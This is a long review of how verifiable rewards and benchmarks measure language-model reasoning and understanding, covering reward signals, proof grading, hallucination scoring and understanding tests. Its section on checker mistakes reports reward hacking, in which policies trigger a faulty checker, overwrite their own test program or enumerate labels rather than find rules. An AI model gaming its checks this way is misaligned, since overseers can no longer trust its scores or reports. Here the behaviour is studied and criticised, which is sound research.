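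A reward from a checking program seemed to solve most of the problems with earlier rewards. The program costs almost nothing to run and needs no raters, and a confident tone or a tidy list can't make it accept 418 when the correct answer is 408. Gupta and Joshi cite one group of researchers who called exact matching unhackable, and a survey that argued a policy can't trick a compiler or a proof checker.

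Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that the method needs problems with known answers or tests and usually gives feedback only at the end. Training therefore makes a pointless detour in a correct solution more probable, along with the step that solved the problem.

### Mistakes in the checker

According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject between 7 and 14 per cent of correct ones. For example, a checker may reject 0.5 because the answer key has 1/2.

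Random mistakes by a checker do surprisingly little harm. If it reverses 40 per cent of its verdicts, right answers still receive an average reward of 0.6 and wrong ones 0.4, so training still favours right answers, but only a fifth as strongly as usual. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9 per cent when the rewards were correct. A Llama model collapsed when 30 per cent of the rewards were wrong.

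A checker's mistakes are much more harmful when the policy can trigger them. When researchers made a checker accept any answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a clean checker. In another experiment, the policy could overwrite the program that tested its code. It learned to do so in 99.9 per cent of attempts, while solving about 1 per cent of the problems.

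In a subtler case, a benchmark required models to find a rule that explains a set of labelled examples, but its checker tested only whether the labels came out right. Models trained with verifiable rewards learned to list the labels one by one without finding any rule, and one model did this on up to 74 per cent of the hard tasks. Such a list is a small version of Block's machine with its stored replies, because it gives the right output only for the cases it contains.

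### Improvement from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards therefore produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards, without any information about which answers were right.

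The researchers attribute this to *clipping*, a part of the training method that keeps each update small. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion of its starting value, often 20 per cent, the method ignores further pushes in the same direction. A token that starts at 90 per cent can rise to 100 without reaching its upper limit of 108, but downward pushes stop counting at 72. A token that starts at 2 per cent stops at 2.4 on the way up and 1.6 on the way down. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, so the pushes would cancel out on average without clipping, but clipping makes the model drift towards the outputs it already produces most often.

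Qwen2.5-Math already tended to write its reasoning as computer code without running it, and this habit seems to help the model. The share of its answers with such code rose during training from 65 per cent to over 90. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from the same rewards.

Other researchers doubt that this is the whole explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the benchmark's problems were already in the Qwen models' training data. On fresh problems, only correct rewards brought steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes a switch inside the model from reasoning to memorised answers. However, it treats a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which partly assumes the conclusion. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that a Llama model improved with spurious rewards on two kinds of task even though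 it almost never wrote code, so writing code can't explain every such gain.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the scores that several papers reported for their models before training. They compared these scores with official or standardised results for the same models, and *Spurious Rewards* comes first on their list of discrepancies. If a model scores badly before training only because it puts its answers in the wrong format, learning the format will raise its score even if it learns no mathematics.

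Each of these explanations could account for part of the 21.4 points. They all imply that a higher score after training with correct rewards is weak evidence that the rewards taught the model new mathematics. For stronger evidence, a developer would need to compare the improvement with the gain from random rewards, on problems the model can't have seen.

### Right answers without proofs

Even a perfect answer checker evaluates only the answer, not the reasoning behind it. A problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad illustrates the difference. Each entry in a row of Pascal's triangle is raised to the power *k*, and the results are averaged. The task is to find every *k* for which this average is a whole number in every row.

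The row 1, 2, 1 gives (2 + 2^*k*)/3, which is 4/3 for *k* = 1, 2 for *k* = 2, 10/3 for *k* = 3 and 6 for *k* = 4. This is a whole number only when *k* is even, so the row rules out every odd *k*. A few more rows suggest that every even *k* works. A model that boxed "all even *k*" at this point would earn the full reward without doing the hard part, which is proving that even *k* works for all of the infinitely many rows.

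Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave the competition's six problems to eleven reasoning models and had people with olympiad experience grade the proofs. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven averaged 2.0 or less. On the problem about Pascal's triangle, no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7. Yet leading models at the time matched or beat the top human contestants in competitions that ask only for final answers.

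Some of the errors look like habits learned from training on answers. Many models boxed an answer to problems that didn't ask for one. QwQ, for example, found that all even *k* satisfy one problem's condition but boxed only 2. Models also checked small cases and asserted the general pattern without proof, which is a good strategy when only the answer counts. They nearly always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know whether they have. Petrov and colleagues attribute the boxed answers to training, which is very plausible. The link to training is less certain for the other habits, since nobody retrained the models with a different reward to see whether the habits went away.

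An AI judge was not yet a good substitute for the human graders. Even when given a marking scheme and a correct solution, o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, while the human graders gave them 0.9.

The low scores have since risen. Eight months later, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* on a model trained with a reward for the proof itself. They first trained a grader. Mathematicians marked sample proofs 1 for complete, 0.5 for sound with minor gaps and 0 for fatally flawed, and the grader's reward depended on how close its mark came to theirs.

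The grader could still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right mark while inventing the errors it listed. The researchers trained a second grader to check whether the listed errors were real and justified the mark, and multiplied the first grader's reward by the second's score. The average quality score that the second grader gave the error reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

The model that writes the proofs also has to grade them. Its reward is 0.76 times the mark for the proof plus 0.24 times a mark for the self-assessment, so a complete proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. If a proof is fatally flawed, the model receives 0.24 for accurately identifying the flaws and nothing for claiming the proof is perfect. A reward for the boxed answer gives no such credit for recognising a failure.

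The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a long search in which it wrote, criticised and rewrote many proofs of each problem. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Experts marked the final proofs, so these results don't rely on scores from the grader that supplied the reward.

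The reward is again a model's estimate, though, and in the last two rounds of training automatic labels replaced the experts' marks entirely. Rewards for reasoning steps can go wrong like any other. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a model that scored each step. When researchers rephrased the policy's answers, 43 per cent of the gain in reward vanished, because that part had come from the wording.

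### Why a guess always pays

Few tests or rewards give a model credit for admitting that it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a major reason why models state falsehoods with confidence. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points from answering.

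| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 |
| 50% | +0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 75% | +0.75 | +0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.60 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L*, answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right, *p*, is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). A penalty of 3 therefore makes answering worthwhile only above 75 per cent confidence, and a penalty of 9 only above 90 per cent. A verifiable reward of 1 or 0 doesn't penalise wrong answers. During training, a lucky guess also makes the model more likely to guess on the next question.

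OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the same work, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, with 24 per cent right, but it got 75 per cent wrong and hardly ever declined to answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined the rest.

With a penalty of 3, the scores per hundred questions would be −201 for o4-mini and −56 for the newer model. A program that always printed "I don't know" would score 0 and beat both. The newer model was more cautious, but it was right on only 46 per cent of the questions it answered. The penalized scores are a little unfair, because nobody had told either model about a penalty.

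A later version of the research, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), removed this objection by stating the scoring rule in the question itself. It tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined to answer more often as the stakes rose, but at the equivalent of a penalty of 3 or 9 all four still scored below zero. The researchers also tried a simple precaution: the model answers twice and declines if its two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the rule stated, the precaution improved the score at every penalty.

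The arithmetic proves that guessing maximises such a score, but not that scoring is the main cause of false statements. Kalai and colleagues themselves say that the falsehoods begin in pretraining. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but the scoring rule rewards guessing instead.

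### Code that passes its tests

A set of tests serves as the answer key for code. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, compares grading by tests with grading by people. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed all the tests on 38 per cent of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts by hand, including four that had passed, and found none that the project could have accepted without changes.

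All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting problems. One didn't do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing attempt, compared with the roughly 80 minutes people had taken to do the original tasks. Such code is therefore still useful, but much less useful than one would expect from the test results alone.

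The sample was tiny, and METR's staff do not decide what these projects accept. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 human patches that their projects had previously accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, the best-known benchmark of this kind. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches.

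METR scaled the models' scores to that figure, so a model would score 50 if maintainers accepted 34 per cent of its patches. Even after this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 points lower with maintainers than on the tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Many rejections concerned style, but other patches broke something else or didn't fix the problem. The models had only one attempt each, whereas human contributors can usually revise a patch after criticism. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025.

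Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject an equally good alternative. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) abandons the benchmark for another reason: its tasks had increasingly leaked into training data.

### The proofs of 2026

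In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture, implies that the prime numbers are, in a certain sense, spread out as randomly as possible. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. A 76,000-line version followed within a week, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed that version too with independent computer checks.

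Lean guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks of formal problems that produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. The risk is much smaller for a famous conjecture, because its statement is short and many experts can read it. The theorem is therefore as certain as mathematics gets, but that certainty doesn't show what anybody now understands.

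The geometer William Thurston argued in "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994) that the job of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics. He recalled quickly proving many of the main theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, and writing them up in a style that was hard to follow. Within a few years, people were leaving the field and advising students to avoid it. Thurston concluded that his colleagues had wanted to understand the subject for themselves, not just know the answers. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into sharing his way of thinking.

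The number theorist Michael Harris applied this view to AI in an essay for Boston Review in June 2026. He recalled the first famous computer proof, from 1976, which used 1,200 hours of computing to show that four colours are enough for any map. Few people seriously doubted it, but the mathematician Frank Bonsall complained that a proof can't give personal understanding if part of it is "hidden away in a box". Harris thinks mathematicians care about the primes because they want to know the reason for a pattern or its absence. A proof checker can confirm a proof without giving that reason. Harris reported that many colleagues imagined the defeat of human understanding as a million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

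Five months later the first version was 17 times as long as that. A person reading one line a minute for eight hours a day would need about 97 years to finish it, and about five months to finish the shorter one. Reading a formal proof line by line is also a poor way to find its main idea, though Harris quotes a colleague, Emily Riehl, who values formal proofs because they make explicit the steps that ordinary proofs leave unstated.

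Kakaes reports in *Transformation*, a *Quanta* dispatch on mathematics and AI, that in August Alpöge announced a solution to a question from 1947. The question was whether the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", a consistent way of labelling its points with complex numbers, and Alpöge's answer was that it does. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called the nearly 100-page paper, written with Claude, "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Alpöge agreed, and admitted to having been too excited to explain the result clearly.

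Boris Alexeev at OpenAI then proved a version of the statement formally. Abouzaid said this was making people confident that the result was correct, but that the work of digesting the original proof had only just begun. Another mathematician, Phillip Engel, redid the computations and wrote a clearer account, and he expects the construction to lead to a whole family of others. A machine's proof can therefore advance human understanding in Thurston's sense if somebody explains it, and Thurston's own experience suggests that a human proof may need explaining too.

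### Does solving the problem show understanding?

The evidence so far concerns readers, but there is also a strong case that a system that settles such problems must itself understand a good deal. Recall, the obvious rival explanation for a correct answer, can't explain a proof that nobody had written before. Harris, who is unsympathetic to this conclusion, quotes a philosophical definition of mathematical understanding as "possession of abilities that enable one to carry out" reasoning successfully. A system that proves the Riemann hypothesis has such abilities. Hills's list also supports the conclusion, since the writer of a long proof must repeatedly draw the right inference from premises that no textbook has combined.

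The system may have searched by trial and error, since Lean rejects every wrong step and a program can fail a million times and keep whatever passes, but a blind search would be hopeless. If each of 76,000 lines offered only two choices, there would be about 10^22,878 possible proofs, far more than the 10^1500 conversations in Block's machine. Dividing the proof into lemmas and checking each one separately shrinks the search enormously, but something has to come up with useful lemmas. Whatever guided the search must have contained a lot of information about which mathematical facts depend on which others, and many philosophers think understanding consists of grasping such dependence.

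Some of that guidance was human. By Alpöge's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, Alpöge steered the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. If the six-sphere paper is a guide, the evidence on explanation, another of Hills's abilities, is also less impressive. This counts only a little against the model, because Alpöge took the blame for the writing and good mathematicians can also write badly.

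Under Wilkenfeld's theory that understanding is compression, cutting the proof from 17 million lines to 76,000 could reflect a much better grasp of why the theorem holds. The reduction could also come from deleting steps and keeping every deletion that Lean accepts, which takes no insight, so the line count isn't enough to tell which happened. A better test would be to change one of the theorem's assumptions and ask the model, without access to Lean, where the proof fails and whether anything can repair it. The next section discusses tests with altered questions.

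### Skill at tasks without a checker

A model could excel at proofs and code because training rewarded those skills, yet remain mediocre at tasks that no program can score. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. METR reported the same month that the best public models can complete checkable tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, and that they are also getting better at hard-to-score tasks. Both descriptions can be true if models are improving at both kinds of task but faster at the checkable ones.

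METR's comparisons of code give a closer view because they measure, in the same piece of work, both the quality that tests check and the quality they don't. In the 2025 comparison, poor documentation and missing tests were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed. The 2026 comparison is more encouraging, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on its predecessor mainly in code quality, which the benchmark's tests don't measure.

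That improvement may have carried over from training on checkable tasks, or Anthropic may have trained for it directly, for instance with rubrics. METR's data can't show which happened. Scores from maintainers rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the estimate is uncertain, and the difference is no longer statistically significant if METR includes only the leading model of each period.

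It is easy to overestimate how much training on some tasks improves a model's performance on others when the other tasks also have answer keys. A model that has learned to put its answer where a program checks for it scores higher on every test with the same format, whatever the subject. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines this problem.

People who score tasks without an answer key often disagree, even with their own projects' past decisions. In METR's review, maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had previously accepted. Without METR's correction for this, a model that wrote code as well as those contributors would have appeared to fail about a third of the time.

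## Tests meant to show depth of understanding, 2023 to 2026

Experts often disagree about open-ended work, so researchers testing understanding mostly kept to questions with definite answers and looked for ways to make recall useless. In 2019, the HANS test had similarly made a few grammatical shortcuts useless. Later models were trained on so much more text that test writers needed questions that hardly anyone had written down but that anyone who understood the subject could answer easily.

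### Familiar tasks under changed rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed a rule in each. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9. Base 9 has no digit 9, so when the units column adds up to nine, it gives 0 and carries 1. With the carried 1, the next column also adds up to nine. Someone who understands carrying can adapt by carrying at nine instead of ten, which someone who has only memorised ordinary sums can't do.

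Other tasks involved a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0, chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and a drawing of a house upside down. A model might fail these simply by missing the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore also asked a much easier question that depends on it, such as which number comes after 28 in base 9. (It is 30.)

All four models, including GPT-4, did substantially worse under the changed rules, and some arithmetic scores fell from almost perfect to almost zero. GPT-4 usually got the easy questions right, so failing to understand the changed rule can't explain most of its errors. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in 9 and 11, which are closer to 10. GPT-4 also did best at placing chords on a retuned guitar when the tuning was popular. If scores depend on how often people write about a rule,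 the models are probably relying partly on recall.

Reciting explained only part of the models' performance. Under the changed rules, most scores stayed above chance, and models that did well under the usual rules tended to do well again. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model.

The researchers did not test people. They expect people would manage the changed tasks given enough time, but some loss of accuracy is compatible with understanding. For example, a musician naming the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key may first find it in the familiar key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one.

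The models in this study date from early 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length. Systems that prove research theorems can very probably now do two-digit sums in base 9. But the study's questions and the models' answers are public, so a good score on the same set would now be weaker evidence of understanding. A new test would need a rule for which nobody has published exercises.

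Rewording a question without changing its meaning avoids the problem of added difficulty. Ananya, in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, describes an experiment that did this, by Erik Arakelyan of the University of Copenhagen and colleagues. They took pairs of sentences that six models had classified correctly and paraphrased the second sentence in each. In one pair, a sentence about beads of perspiration on a man's brow implies "Sweat built up upon his face". On sentences from outside the training data, models changed as many as 58 per cent of their decisions. People had checked that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, so differences in meaning are unlikely to explain the changes.

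### School arithmetic with new numbers

A researcher can also keep the rules and change only the details. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, October 2024) applied this method to GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school word problems. The researchers, most of them at Apple, turned 100 of its questions into templates and filled in new names and numbers to make 50 variants of each. They tested 25 models and tried two harder versions, one with extra clauses and one with an irrelevant remark.

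| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The extra clauses make a problem longer. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. The longer version lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes and takes 25 per cent off bills over $10, so an hour costs $18. People would make more mistakes on the longer version too, so the small models' lower accuracy on it shows that their arithmetic was fragile, but not that they lacked understanding.

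The more controversial finding was that most models scored higher on the original questions than on the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that the models matched patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. But each original score comes from only 100 questions. For Gemma2-9b-it, the scores on the 50 sets of variants had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, and the original score was 2.6 standard deviations above their average. The gap was 1.5 standard deviations for Phi-3-mini, which could easily be luck, and close to zero for GPT-4o.

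*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, used the study by Mirzadeh and colleagues as an example of weak statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated each original score as exact. They later acknowledged that their results would not be significant if each original score were treated as a sample, as the critics assumed.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a method that accounts for some questions being harder than others. Only 8 showed a significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close. Adjusting for this difference removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. The difference also weakens another argument for the original conclusion, that 21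 of the 25 models did better on the original questions. All 25 answered the same 100 questions, so if those had slightly easier numbers, most of the models would do worse on the variants.

The losses in the last column are far too large for such explanations to account for. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and a Llama model subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In another, a shopper's bill comes to $291 at current prices, and the question includes the remark that prices were 10 per cent lower last year. o1-preview took off the 10 per cent and answered $261.90. Some models still made such mistakes after seeing eight worked versions of the same problem that left out the irrelevant remark.

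*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant remarks, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks for 945 questions. Accuracy fell by about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then filtered out questions with remarks that a reasonable person might include in the calculation, which left 117. On these, the three models lost between 0 and 2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no loss. GPT-4o was also in the original study, so better models can't explain the difference.

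The post concludes that the models guessed sensibly, because people don't usually mention irrelevant things. That is plausible for the kiwis, which someone might discard for being too small. It is less convincing for some of the remarks the audit removed, such as "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", because a careful reader would ignore last month's price. Since a language model decided which remarks were ambiguous, it may have kept mainly those that language models handle easily. Testing people on the full set would show whether the questions or the models were at fault, but the post reports no such test.

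Either way, the newer models' success on the filtered questions shows little more than that they can reliably do school arithmetic and ignore a plainly irrelevant remark.

### Larger versions of the same puzzle

A person who has learned to multiply three-digit numbers can multiply five-digit ones, with more effort. Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 and two older models could do the same. Ananya reports that the models were perfect on one- and two-digit numbers but hardly ever right on four- and five-digit ones. The team then trained GPT-3 further on almost every problem up to four digits by two. It became nearly perfect on the problems it had seen but did poorly on new ones. Sometimes the final answer was right but the steps were wrong, which Dziri sees as a sign of memorisation.

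In June 2025, Apple researchers applied the same idea to puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They tested models trained to reason at length, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg for temporary storage. The player moves one disk at a time and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves without changing the method.

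The models' accuracy dropped to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size, which varied by model and type of puzzle. Near that size, they also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. They failed at about the same size even when the prompt included a step-by-step solution method. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Newspapers including *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered the study.

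Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which Claude Opus wrote. Part of the reply concerns the length of the answers. A move takes about ten tokens to write down, and Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write at most 64,000 tokens. Lawsen also notes that tiny error rates add up over long answers. To illustrate this, the last column below assumes that a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time.

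| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically none |

A model with a very small, constant chance of error on each move would therefore go from near-perfect to near-zero accuracy as the stack grew, even if it knew the method. Many people who understand the puzzle would also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves. The failure even when the prompt included the method fits this explanation, because carrying out the steps was the difficult part.

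A constant error rate can't explain all the results. It should have put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first mistake at about the same move with 10 disks as with 12, but the model made more than 100 correct moves with 10 and went wrong before move 50 with 12. The token limit can't explain the early failures either, since most models failed before nine disks and the limit allows about twelve. Lawsen suggests that models cut long answers short before they reach the limit, and cites an output that stopped with a remark about not wanting to make the answer too long.

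Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still failed at around eight disks, so long answers aren't the whole problem. However, one wrong move still ruined an attempt, so a small chance of error on each move could add up. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse, often moving disks back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule.

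Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a reliable estimate. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so a model could pass by recalling the program, which makes this a poor test of whether it understands the puzzle. Apple's version is also a poor test, because a model can fail it through small slips. It would be better to ask for a program that also follows an unfamiliar rule.

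Apple made a plainer mistake with River Crossing. In this puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. For the larger groups, the researchers used a boat that holds three people. Lawsen pointed out that six or more pairs can't cross in such a boat, so the models had received zero on puzzles with no solution. That invalidates the results for those groups, but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure with three pairs, which need only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has few worked examples of this puzzle with larger groups, which would make recall less useful.

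When tested only on solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. The number of pairs overstates the difficulty, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this moves any number of people without separating an actor from their agent. There is no such simple routine for four or five pairs in a boat for three, and Gemini did worst on those puzzles.

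The claim of a fundamental barrier has not held up well. These studies tested models from the first half of 2025. In 2026, METR found public models completing day-long tasks, which involve far more dependent steps than an eight-disk puzzle, although a model doing them can usually run programs and correct its mistakes. The narrower finding that the 2025 models were bad at writing out long exact sequences unaided still stands.

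### Explaining a concept and using it

People usually understand more than they can produce; most readers, for example, can follow a novel they couldn't have written. Peter West and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models may be able to produce more than they understand. GPT-4 and other models often gave wrong answers when the researchers asked them about text and images that models had generated. Dziri, one of the researchers, told Ananya that this is a paradox, because for people "understanding is a prerequisite" for producing correct text.

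In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues proposed a theory of when tests of understanding work. Examiners ask only a few of the countless possible questions about a subject. The researchers argue that this is enough for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways.

Let *X* be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An *interpretation* is a function *f*: *X* → {0, 1} that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, *f\**, is correct. *F*_h is the set of interpretations that people may have. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions *S* ⊆ *X* such that

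if *f* ∈ *F*_h and *f*(*x*) = *f\**(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f\**.

A person who answers every question in a keystone correctly must have the correct interpretation of the concept. Suppose that people only ever have three ideas of what a haiku is: a poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5, or any poem with three short lines. An examiner can then ask them whether a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables is a haiku. Only people with the first idea, the correct one, will say no, so this single question is a keystone.

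A language model may have an interpretation that no person has. For example, it might reject the examiner's poem but accept one with lines of 5, 7 and 6 syllables. Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model has *potemkin understanding* if *f*(*x*) = *f\**(*x*) for every *x* in a keystone but *f* ≠ *f\**. They call each *x* that the model gets wrong a *potemkin*, after the sham Potemkin villages. Keystones are a valid test for models if *F*_l, the set of interpretations that models may have, equals *F*_h or is a subset of it.

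The researchers looked for potemkins using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define each concept, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify examples, generate new ones that met extra conditions, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem that followed it, and then correctly judged that its own words did not rhyme.

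The *potemkin rate* is the share of wrong answers a model gives about concepts it has defined correctly. Random guessing would get half of the classifications right, so the researchers doubled the error rate on that task so that a rate of 1 corresponds to chance.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

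One online critic complained that doubling made the results look worse, and halved all three rates to undo it. Halving is right for classification but wrong for the other two tasks because, according to the captions, only the classification figures were doubled. The detailed results confirm this. GPT-4o's rate for generating examples in game theory was 0.78, or seven failures in nine concepts, and doubling a whole number of failures can't give seven.

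The critic's other objections are stronger. The study had no human baseline, so the 28 or 40 per cent can't be compared with what people would score. The critic also objects that people memorise definitions they can't apply, like the student with the textbook in the first section. If so, a definition is not a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this by also requiring several correct classifications before counting a concept as understood. With that requirement, the models did only modestly better on further examples. The researchers also give examples of mistakes that people who understand the concept would not make, but these don't show how often people make other mistakes.

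Some of the tasks test more than understanding of the concept. A model might have to construct a game with three options per player, an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes and no repeated payoffs, which someone who understands Pareto optimality could easily get wrong. For psychological biases, models classified posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct answer was the majority vote of three psychologists. Models did worst at classification on these posts, where the right answer is most open to dispute, but made few errors generating examples of the same biases.

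The theory also treats any error as proof of a wrong interpretation, because then *f* ≠ *f\**. By that standard, hardly anyone would count as understanding a concept, since even people who know it well sometimes slip. A more realistic version would need to separate slips from misunderstandings, for example by repeating the question to see whether the same error comes back.

### Do models agree with themselves?

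A model with a consistent but mistaken idea of a haiku would write bad haikus and then accept them. To find out whether this was the problem, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model to classify its own work in a separate conversation. The models contradicted themselves about 11 per cent of the time. The researchers doubled this rate, as they had done for classification, to get an average *incoherence* score of 0.22.

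GPT-4o contradicted itself on about 32 per cent of examples, but o3-mini, which reasons before answering, did so on fewer than 2 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 was also more consistent than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length. This test needs no outside judge and no human baseline, but a model could be perfectly consistent and still wrong.

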